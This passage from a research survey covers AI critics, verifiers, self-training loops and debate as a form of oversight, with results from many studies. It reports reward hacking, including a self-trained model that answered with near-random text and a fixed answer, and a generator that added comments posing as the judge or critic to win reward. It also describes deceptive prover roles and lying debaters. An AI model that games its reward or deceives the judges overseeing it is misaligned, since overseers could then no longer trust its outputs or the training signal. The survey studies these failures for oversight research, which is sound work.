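Verdicts were right 81.3% of the time. Good critiques came with 68% of the right verdicts and 78% of the wrong ones, so in this sample a right verdict was no sign of a good critique. A critic can, for example, point out a real weakness and still draw the wrong conclusion about the final answer.

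Tang and colleagues therefore have the critic read a solution, critique it and write a corrected solution, and they score only the corrected answer. Half of the original solutions are already right, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50%. The table gives average scores, as percentages, over eight sets of questions.

| Model | Solving alone | Correcting other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
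| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 55.8 |

The best solver was only the third-best critic. The top critic was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, but its lead is weaker evidence than it looks because its solving score may understate its ability. On college mathematics, it got 20.1% when solving alone, about half of what most of the others got, but 44.1% after criticising and redoing its own answers. Its first answers may have had a formatting problem. Mistral-Large is a clearer example, since it solved far fewer problems than Qwen2.5-72B-Math but corrected solutions slightly better.

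On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Math got 86.3% right by itself but only 38.0% when it started from another model's solution. The DeepSeek-based model that Wang, Song and colleagues trained on its own critiques also did worse when it started from another model's solution, though the drop was smaller. These scores depend on the ability to repair a solution as well as to criticise it, so we can't tell from them which of the two failed.

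The proofs collected by Pandit and colleagues test whether a model can detect a flaw separately from whether it can locate it, and do not require a repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy was 85.7% when it had to tell flawed proofs from sound ones. It scored 52.5% when it had to name the first wrong step in each flawed proof and recognise the sound ones. GPT-5 fell from 89.7% to 70.6%. The much smaller open model gpt-oss-20B nearly matched Gemini on the first task, with 83.9%, but scored 46.1% on the second.

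Naming one step out of many is harder than choosing between two verdicts, so some drop was inevitable. The score also depended on how the question was asked. Gemini's rose from 52.5% to 66.1% when it judged every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. Even so, a proof checker can correctly reject a proof while pointing to a step that is fine, and a person who relied on its explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place.

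### Frontier models in 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested few reasoning models, and their newest models date from 2025. The two reasoning models they tested as verifiers still found it harder to catch wrong answers from stronger generators, though their detection of errors declined less steeply. Measurements on newer models support parts of this pattern.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models at judging the same olympiad-level proofs, which human experts had graded. The larger models were better verifiers, but balanced accuracy ranged only from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models recognised sound proofs about as well and fell behind mainly because they accepted more flawed ones.

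Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject sound proofs. The smaller models sometimes repeated a proof's flawed reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap in the proof with their own argument and gave the proof credit for it.

Naik and colleagues then had an AI coding agent search for prompts that avoid these habits. Using 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120B found all but 3 of 140 errors at least once, but with the best single prompt it found only 108. Rejecting a proof after any one objection would also reject many sound proofs, so in a separate test they accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 judgments approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. The smaller models could therefore recognise more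 errors than they normally reported, but doing so took 12 judgments per proof.

Even the best models have different strengths as judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether work met a list of requirements. Their overall scores were similar, but on average their mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On research tasks, Claude was strict about facts and formatting, while the other two often accepted partial reasoning.

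When models check their own work, switching models changes both the generator and the verifier. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They tested each agent's first complete solution with the official marking program, then looked at whether the agent's own checks had exposed any error. Results for five of the ten agents follow, in per cent.

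| Agent | First solutions correct | Wrong first solutions detected | Solutions correct after passing the agent's own check | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 63.4 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 67.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 64.2 | 75.5 |

Across the ten agents, those with better first solutions caught a smaller share of their own mistakes (correlation about −0.87). We would expect this if, as agents improve, the difficulty of finding their mistakes grows faster than their ability to find them. But the comparison cannot separate these two changes, and agents may also judge their own work more leniently than others' work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that six models answering questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers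 more readily than other models' wrong answers.

The agents' checks were far more useful than the 3-point gain in the worked example would suggest. A passed check raised the chance that GPT-5.5's solution was correct by 15 points, from 49% to 64%, compared with about 18 points for Qwen3.5-9B. One likely reason is that an agent can run its program and see it fail, which a verifier reading a mathematical solution cannot do. The stronger agents were also much better at repairing the errors they found. Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its mistakes than GPT-5.5 did, but it finished with 26.6% of its tasks correct, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

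## Training both roles together, and whether the gains continue

As a generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to detect, so a fixed verifier gradually becomes less useful. Developers who want improvement to continue therefore train both roles, either in one model or in two. The argument that the roles will keep improving each other has four premises.

1. More accurate verdicts make a more accurate reward.
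2. A more accurate reward produces a better generator.
3. The better generator makes subtler mistakes, which give the verifier harder practice.
4. The verifier learns from this practice fast enough to keep up with the generator.

The verifier can learn from subtle mistakes only if something, such as an answer key, an expert or a computer program, identifies them as mistakes. Otherwise, the labels have to come from the models being trained, and the verifier may learn to repeat its own errors.

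For the verifier to keep up with the generator is also a stricter condition than mutual improvement. Suppose a generator is right 50% of the time, and the answers its verifier approves are right 60% of the time. In each round, training closes part of this 10-point gap, and every point the generator gains raises the accuracy of the approved answers by m points. The gap stays open only if m is at least 1. If m is below 1, the gap shrinks each round, and the generator's total gain is 10/(1 − m) points. With m = 0, the verifier doesn't improve and the generator stops at 60%. With m = 0.5, the two roles improve each other, but the generator still stops at 70%.

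In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap almost closed within two or three rounds. In terms of this simple model, m was well below 1 when a language model practiced answering but not judging.

### A loop that began with expert grades

Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2, their system for writing proofs, around this kind of loop. To get the first labels, they collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

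Experts also scored the verifier's lists of faults, and the second grader described in the first section was trained on those scores. The verifier's reward then became its grading accuracy multiplied by the second grader's score.

The verifier's grades in turn became the reward for a generator. The generator could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it was a poor judge of its own work. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

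reward = 0.76 × verifier's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the generator's own grade × quality of its fault list

The table gives the highest reward available in several cases.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a worthless proof gets some reward for admitting it, but none for claiming the proof is perfect. A correct proof earns a much larger reward, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

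However, the formula treats a self-assessment as accurate if it agrees with the verifier, so it penalises a generator for reporting flaws that the verifier misses. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and grades the proof 1, a generator that also overlooks the flaw can receive the full reward, while one that reports it and grades its own proof 0 receives only 0.76.

In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. They merged both abilities into one model, which became the next round's verifier. The generator's new proofs needed labels, and grading them by hand became slower as the errors became subtler. The researchers therefore automated the work:

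1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several further checks decide by majority whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive these checks, the proof receives that grade. If no reported fault survives, it receives a 1.
4. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

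A verifier can produce labels that are better than its ordinary verdicts by analyzing the same proof many times and combining the results. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding one. Training on the combined results can teach the verifier to find in one attempt flaws that previously took many. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, repeating the analysis does not help, and the faulty proof enters the training data labeled as perfect.

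With a large search at test time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, and on the other problems it usually found real faults in its attempts. This is strong evidence that a trained verifier can provide a useful reward where no answer key exists. The model was also far larger than those in most of the training experiments.

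The evidence that the cycle itself caused the gains is weaker. Shao and colleagues do not compare the system with one whose verifier stopped learning after the first round. They used their own verifier to mark some of their other tests, which favours a generator trained to satisfy it. These tests include one in which the system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems.

### Training on the model's own agreement

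Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, removed the outside labels. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that matched it. The vote has the same function in the training loop as a verdict and changes as the model changes, although no step in the method involves reading or criticising a solution.

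At first, training on the votes worked about as well as training on the true answers. On two of the three training sets, MATH and past AIME problems, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems was roughly double its accuracy before training and matched that of a copy trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model also improved at a similar rate to the copy, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. The copy kept improving, and the model's peak was only about 75% of the level the copy finally reached.

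As accuracy fell, the model's agreement with itself suddenly rose. It had begun to respond to every question with almost random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the highest possible reward even when the answer is wrong, because 32 identical answers always match the most common one. Training on MATH led to the same collapse after more than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

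- **Stopping early.** They used true answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, to detect the peak.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the votes from the untrained model once and kept them. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as with updated votes.
- **Using easier problems.** They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the level of training with true answers on the full set. This worked even when they selected the problems by how much the model's answers agreed, which requires no answer key.

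The result with fixed labels is the most direct evidence against the loop argument. Updating the votes should have helped if a better generator produced better labels for its next round, but it mainly made training less stable.

The early gains are also hard to interpret. Shao, Li and colleagues greatly improved the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even with coin-flip rewards, so much of the early success may have had little to do with whether the votes were right.

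### Updating or freezing the verifier

A verifier that reads an answer might do better than a vote among sampled answers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, combined verification with voting without outside labels. In their main ablations, Qwen3-4B-Base answers each problem 64 times, and the next step depends on how well the answers agree.

If at least 60% of the answers agree, the most common one becomes the label. The model trains on it as a generator and also practises judging answers against it. If fewer than 40% agree, the model checks its five most common answers by substituting them into the problem. The most common answer that passes becomes the label, and if none passes, the model skips the problem. Between these thresholds, the method uses the vote alone. The model is meant to learn to judge on problems it can already solve and then use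 this skill on harder ones. On problems with little agreement, the verifier's labels were more accurate than the vote's, by more than five points at best, but elsewhere the verifier made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues then froze the verifier and continued to train the generator. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35%, while an updated verifier's fell almost to zero. On AIME 2025, the generator's first attempts were right 9.8% of the time with the frozen verifier and 18.2% with the updated one, up from 7.8% before training. Freezing also lowered scores on the other four benchmarks in this comparison.

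This directly supports the claim that a generator outgrows a fixed verifier. It is less clear whether the updated verifier became a better judge of correctness. If the error rate measures disagreement with the model's own labels, a verifier could lower it by learning to approve popular answers. Another comparison suggests that the verifier contributed little. The figures are percentages of first attempts that were right.

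| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 11.6 | 75.6 | 8.5 | 47.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Votes and verifier | 13.7 | 76.9 | 13.5 | 45.4 | 35.3 | 37.0 |
| Votes, verifier and variety bonus | 20.1 | 81.6 | 18.2 | 53.7 | 38.1 | 42.3 |

Adding the verifier raised the average by only 1.2 points and slightly lowered the scores on AMC and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The variety bonus, a small reward for successful solutions of unusual length, added 5.4 points, though it may not have worked without the verifier.

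Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, seem to contradict the result on freezing. They observed that Qwen3-8B often cannot find the flaw in its own wrong solution, but can when it also sees a reference solution. They had the model write critiques with the reference in view, then trained a copy to write similar critiques without seeing the reference. They also rewarded this copy for correct verdicts.

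After this training, they froze the verifier and trained the generator to write a solution, read the verifier's critique and revise. They rewarded it if the final answer matched the answer key. They started with a version of the generator that ordinary answer training could no longer improve.

The trained model's first attempts improved even with no critic present. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems it had solved less than 20% of the time. Using the extra training for ordinary answer practice instead brought no gain.

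The two experiments used the verifier differently. Li and colleagues used its verdicts to decide which answers to reward on the hardest problems, so its mistakes directly affected the generator's training. Wu and Raghunathan used the answer key to decide rewards, so a bad critique only made a successful revision less likely. A fixed critic can therefore remain useful as long as something more reliable determines the reward.

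The quality of the critic may not have mattered much for first attempts either. The next table averages the two groups of problems.

| Training | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds of revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Revision using the generator's own critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Revision using the trained verifier's critiques | 31.2 | 43.3 |

In the middle row, the generator wrote its own critiques without special training in critique, and its first attempts improved by 6.1 points, compared with 7.5 points when the trained verifier wrote the critiques. Most of the gain seems to come from practising revision against an answer key. Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator this way for only one round. They expect better generators to provide harder attempts for training the next verifier, but did not test this.

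The generator that had been through answer training revised its work slightly more successfully with its own critiques than with the original model's. This is a small sign of transfer from generation to critique.

### Critics rewarded for the revisions they cause

A verifier can judge an answer correctly without helping a generator repair it. When Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier on verdicts alone, its critiques barely improved revisions. They also tried having a second grader score the critiques, as Shao and colleagues did. This had little effect either, though they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of the original grader.

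A more direct approach is to reward the critic when the revised answer is right. *Critique-RL* reports trying this with a 3-billion-parameter critic and a fixed generator. This simple reward made the critic too cautious, so it seldom spoiled a right answer but fixed few wrong ones. The researchers then gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. This critic corrected more mistakes but also led the generator to change more right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

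To solve this, they first trained the critic on verdicts, using known answers, and then added the reward for revisions while keeping the reward for verdicts. They ran this sequence twice and tested the critic on MATH.

| Critic | Answers correct after revision (%) | Critic's verdicts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| After one round | 48.6 | 82.8 |
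| After two rounds | 51.0 | 86.5 |

The second round helped less than the first. Revised accuracy rose by 4.4 points in the first round and 2.4 in the second, while verdict accuracy rose by 16.3 points and then 3.7. Two rounds are not enough to establish a trend. The generator also never changed, so the critic did not receive the harder mistakes that are supposed to sustain the loop.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, from August 2026, trains both a critic and a writer, each with 8 billion parameters, on writing tasks that have no answer key. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect improved. The researchers used this score to train the critic, then trained the writer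 to favour its successful revisions over its first drafts.

On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, the writer's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with a critic trained once. When the researchers alternated between training the critic and training the writer for three rounds, using the same total amount of data, the score reached 76.7. Three students compared the two trained writers' responses to 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the alternating version on 36 prompts and the other on 5.

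This is the best-matched test of continued training in both roles, but it changed two things at once. In the alternating run, the writer produced new drafts in each round, while in the comparison all the training drafts came from the original writer. The new drafts might have helped even if the critic had stayed the same. The study did not test this by training the writer for three rounds with a frozen critic. The larger judge also supplied outside information in every round, so the gains do not show what the two smaller models could have achieved alone.

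The researchers also tested whether a critic trained with one writer works for another. They trained three critics, each using a different writer's revisions, and then used each one to help train the same Qwen3-8B writer.

| Critic | Gain on WritingBench (points) |
|---|---|
| Fitted to Qwen3-8B | 3.63 |
| Fitted to Qwen3-4B | 2.75 |
| Fitted to Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 3.08 |

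Critics fitted to other writers still helped Qwen3-8B, but less than the critic fitted to it and less than a large critic not fitted to any writer. The other two writers were smaller than Qwen3-8B, though, so their critics may simply have learned to give more basic advice. Another test supports the broader point that a critique's usefulness depends on its reader. A judge rated feedback from larger critics more highly, but on average it helped a given writer little more than feedback from smaller critics did.

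This matters for human oversight because the critic is rewarded for whatever helps a particular model revise well. That model may need only an instruction to change a paragraph, but a person deciding whether to trust the text needs to know why the paragraph is wrong. The students rated the finished responses, not the critiques, so it is still unknown whether fitting a critic to a model makes the critic more or less useful to people.

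### What the loop can gain without outside information

If the labels come only from the model, its own judgments limit what training can achieve. In the notation of the second section, one round of perfect training turns a generator f into one proportional to f · w, where w is the weight that the verifier gives each answer. After T rounds with the same weights, the generator is proportional to f · wᵀ.

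Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and another wrong answer 20% of the time, and the verifier gives these answers weights of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. The right answer's share rises to 43% after one round and 82% after five, and it approaches 100%. If the verifier had given a wrong answer the highest weight, that answer's share would have approached 100% instead. The final accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer has the highest weight among the answers the model gives.

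Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call this kind of self-improvement "sharpening". Training raises the probability of answers the model already rates highly, but an answer it never gives still has a probability of zero.

Training a model on the most common answer among its own attempts can improve it on some questions and make it worse on others. For example, a model might attempt each of 100 questions many times. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most common and makes up 60% of attempts. On the other 40, the right answer makes up 15% of attempts and a wrong answer is more common. A single attempt is right 42% of the time on average. Perfect training on the most common answers raises this to 60%, but the model then never gives the right answer to the other 40 questions.

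Li and colleagues observed this cost in a simpler method that trained on votes alone. Single attempts at AIME 2024 questions were right 10.4% of the time before training and 10.8% afterwards, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 35.5% to 14.9%. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on those 30 questions without giving it the answers, it eventually gave nearly the same response to each question every time. Its accuracy stayed high, but once its attempts agreed, it had nothing more to learn.

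However, the limit on self-improvement can be higher than a model's first answers suggest, because a critique can lead the model to solutions it would hardly ever produce from the question alone. Wu and Raghunathan compared repeated revision with writing several independent drafts and picking one that the verifier accepted, using the same computing power for each method. Revision worked better for the original generator and the one trained with critiques. Selection worked better only for the generator trained on answers alone, which had never learned to use feedback.

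The information available to the model also limits the gains. Without outside labels, everything the model learns comes from its starting weights, the questions and chance. If the weights contain no information about when a small railway opened, more rounds of training won't supply the date. Mathematics is different because the answer follows from the question, so a solver needs only correct reasoning and no new facts, as in a Sudoku. But a model may repeatedly approve the same invalid step, as when automatic labeling marks a flawed proof as perfect.

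Tools offer a way past both limits. Experiments and measurements can supply facts that the weights lack. A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It adds no facts about the world, but it doesn't share the model's blind spots or become less reliable as the generator improves. With such a checker, the loop no longer depends on a learned verifier improving along with the generator. Programs can be checked automatically too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), as Shafayat and colleagues describe it, a model writes its own programming problems and trains on its solutions, which a computer checks by running them.

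These tools establish less than a user usually wants to know. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem. Running a program shows how it behaves only on the cases tried. The computer agents that Luo and colleagues studied still passed many wrong solutions. The agents chose what to check, so faults they had not thought of could go untested.

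## Debates in which one model argues both sides

In a debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In most experiments, both debaters are copies of one model. Each has an incentive to find faults in the other's answer, whereas an agent that chooses its own checks can miss any fault it did not think to test for. Each copy has to defend one answer and attack another, so training a model to debate gives it practice in both generation and critique.

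### The rules and the central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge without help.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who made the most useful true statement.
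5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice's point about the passport is both a critique of Bali and an argument for Alaska. Each debater raises only the point most likely to decide the matter, so they never list every fact about beaches and temperatures.

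The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by being honest, since the opponent would expose a false statement. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

In theory, a judge with little time can settle much harder problems by judging a debate than by checking a certificate. With perfect debaters, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and Bob disagrees. Alice must then say how many lie below 2³⁹, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half in the same way,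 and after 40 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. But Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half to attack.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The liar could mislead the judge only by choosing among real pixels, whereas a language model can also make up evidence.

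### Why both debaters can be the same model

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Using the same weights for both makes them equally strong with no extra effort. It also gives each debater an opponent that improves along with it, so the debate is a game version of the loop described in the previous section.

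A user needs only the opening answer, so after training the model can skip the debate and work as an ordinary generator. Debate training could improve its answers by making the reward more accurate, since the opponent's criticism helps the judge. Practice in criticism could also transfer to generation. Irving and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think and that a strong model might come to challenge its own reasoning before it answers.

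Studies of debate report several measures. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates it wins against another debater, and judge accuracy as how often the judge picks the right answer when two identical copies debate. A high win rate means a model is persuasive, while high judge accuracy means arguments for the right answer tend to be more persuasive. To find out whether debating makes a model a better generator, researchers also have to measure the answers it gives on its own.

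### Training debaters on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can help a judge. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories from the QuALITY dataset. One copy of the model had to defend the right answer and another the most tempting wrong one. Both copies could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In one debate about why a family was travelling, one copy argued that they were missionaries and quoted their plans to have many children on a new planet. The other argued that they wanted money and quoted the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars.

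Each debater made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts, estimated the probability that each side was right.

The debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, and then trained by self-play:

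1. Two copies debated a question, and the researchers picked one side as the target.
2. Whenever the target's turn came, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. The judge's final confidence in the target's side, averaged over the continuations, became the score of each speech.
4. Training made the higher-scoring speech more probable, by an amount that depended on the difference in scores.

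The reward did not depend on which answer was right. The model became much more persuasive over two rounds, each of which added about 7,500 pairs of speeches. Its win rate against the average version of itself from the course of training rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

For comparison, the researchers trained a persuader, which they call a consultant, to argue for one assigned answer with no opponent. It learned to convince the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The researchers also tried two ways of letting the judge hear a persuader for each answer. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

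| What the judge read | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One persuader | 68 |
| A persuader for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72 |
| A persuader for each answer, read together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points of difference in accuracy between a single persuader and a debate. The debaters' replies to each other account for at most two, and some of that may be due to the different training. Verdicts were equally accurate when each debater gave only one speech and could not reply. Refutation, the part of a debate that most resembles critique, contributed little here.

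The opponent seems to have mattered more during training. By the end, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while the persuader quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated itself in its second speech. The correlation between win rates under the trained judge and under GPT-4o was 0.98 for the debaters but 0.51 for the persuaders, apparently because the persuaders had learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

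Arnesen and colleagues measured wins and verdicts but not how well the trained debater answered questions on its own. Their experiment is therefore evidence that debate can help a judge, but it doesn't show whether the debater became better at generating answers.

Hiding the text from the judge also makes debate look more useful than it might be elsewhere, because the judge learns something new from any honest quotation. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024), had already found that judges do better with more persuasive debaters when the text is hidden. Arnesen and colleagues, however, consider this trend unclear for debaters as strong as GPT-4. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), found similar benefits in reading comprehension but not in other tasks. When judges had the same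 information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) put one model in two opposed roles without a debate. In their prover-verifier games, the model's helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepts, and its deceptive role earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Because the two roles never respond to each other, this trains the model to write convincing solutions but not to criticise them.

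### When the judge can see everything

Two studies from 2026 tested debate without hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and abstract puzzles. Adding a critic improved a weak judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It helped only if the critic could classify answers better than the judge could after reading just the opening argument, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The critic's generator-verifier gap (how much better it checks answers than produces them) did not predict where debate would help, since a critic with a large gap may still check answers no better than the judge does.

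In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single persuader instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

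The gain is partly due to the low starting point. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and participants initially scored 41% on a two-way choice, below the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate, their accuracy was only 7.6 points above chance. The results with AI judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate's benefit to human judges may therefore not carry over to models.

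### Answers from models that trained by debating

Fewer studies have measured how debating affects the model's own answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a larger model than most experiments on critique training have used. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses another model's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit mistakes in those verdicts.

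A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge never changed, and the training used no answer key. In the control run, Alice trained on the judge's votes without Bob.

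| Training | Peak accuracy of Alice's solutions (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on known answers. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked: without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters to a developer who has no answer key and so cannot tell when to stop training.

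Alice writes her solution before Bob responds, so these scores measure generation without help from a critic. But they do not establish that practice in criticism improved her solutions, because Bob also kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and Kenton and colleagues think this explains the higher peak. Separating the two effects would require a run in which Bob has his own weights. If Alice did just as well in that run, practice in criticism would have added nothing to her skill. Kenton and colleagues warn that sharing weights may even have done harm, because the two roles can interfere with each other's learning.

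Some preliminary runs used other models as critics without training them. These did no better than runs with no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train along with Alice. This supports the argument that a generator outgrows a fixed critic. But the competition did not produce steady progress. The researchers tested each debater against slightly older and newer versions of its opponent, and found that Bob was no longer clearly improving after about a quarter of training, and Alice after around 40%.

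*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an answer key instead of a judge. A model first solved each problem eight times, then read two of its solutions, thought about both and gave a final answer. Training rewarded correct answers at both stages. The researchers picked the two solutions either at random or to represent the model's two most common answers, and compared the results with training on the first stage alone. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with each model answering by itself.

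| Model | Answers only | With self-debate, random pairs | With self-debate, two most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.7 | 54.8 | 56.3 |

Training the models to choose between rival answers improved their first attempts by 1.3 to 3.6 points. For the two larger models, the extra stage doubled the number of outputs per problem, so some of the gain may come from more training. All three are Qwen models, which often respond well to almost any reward. Liu and colleagues call the method self-debate, but no one argues for either solution and there is no losing side. The method is closer to the mix of answering and judging tasks that helped Ruan and colleagues' code models.

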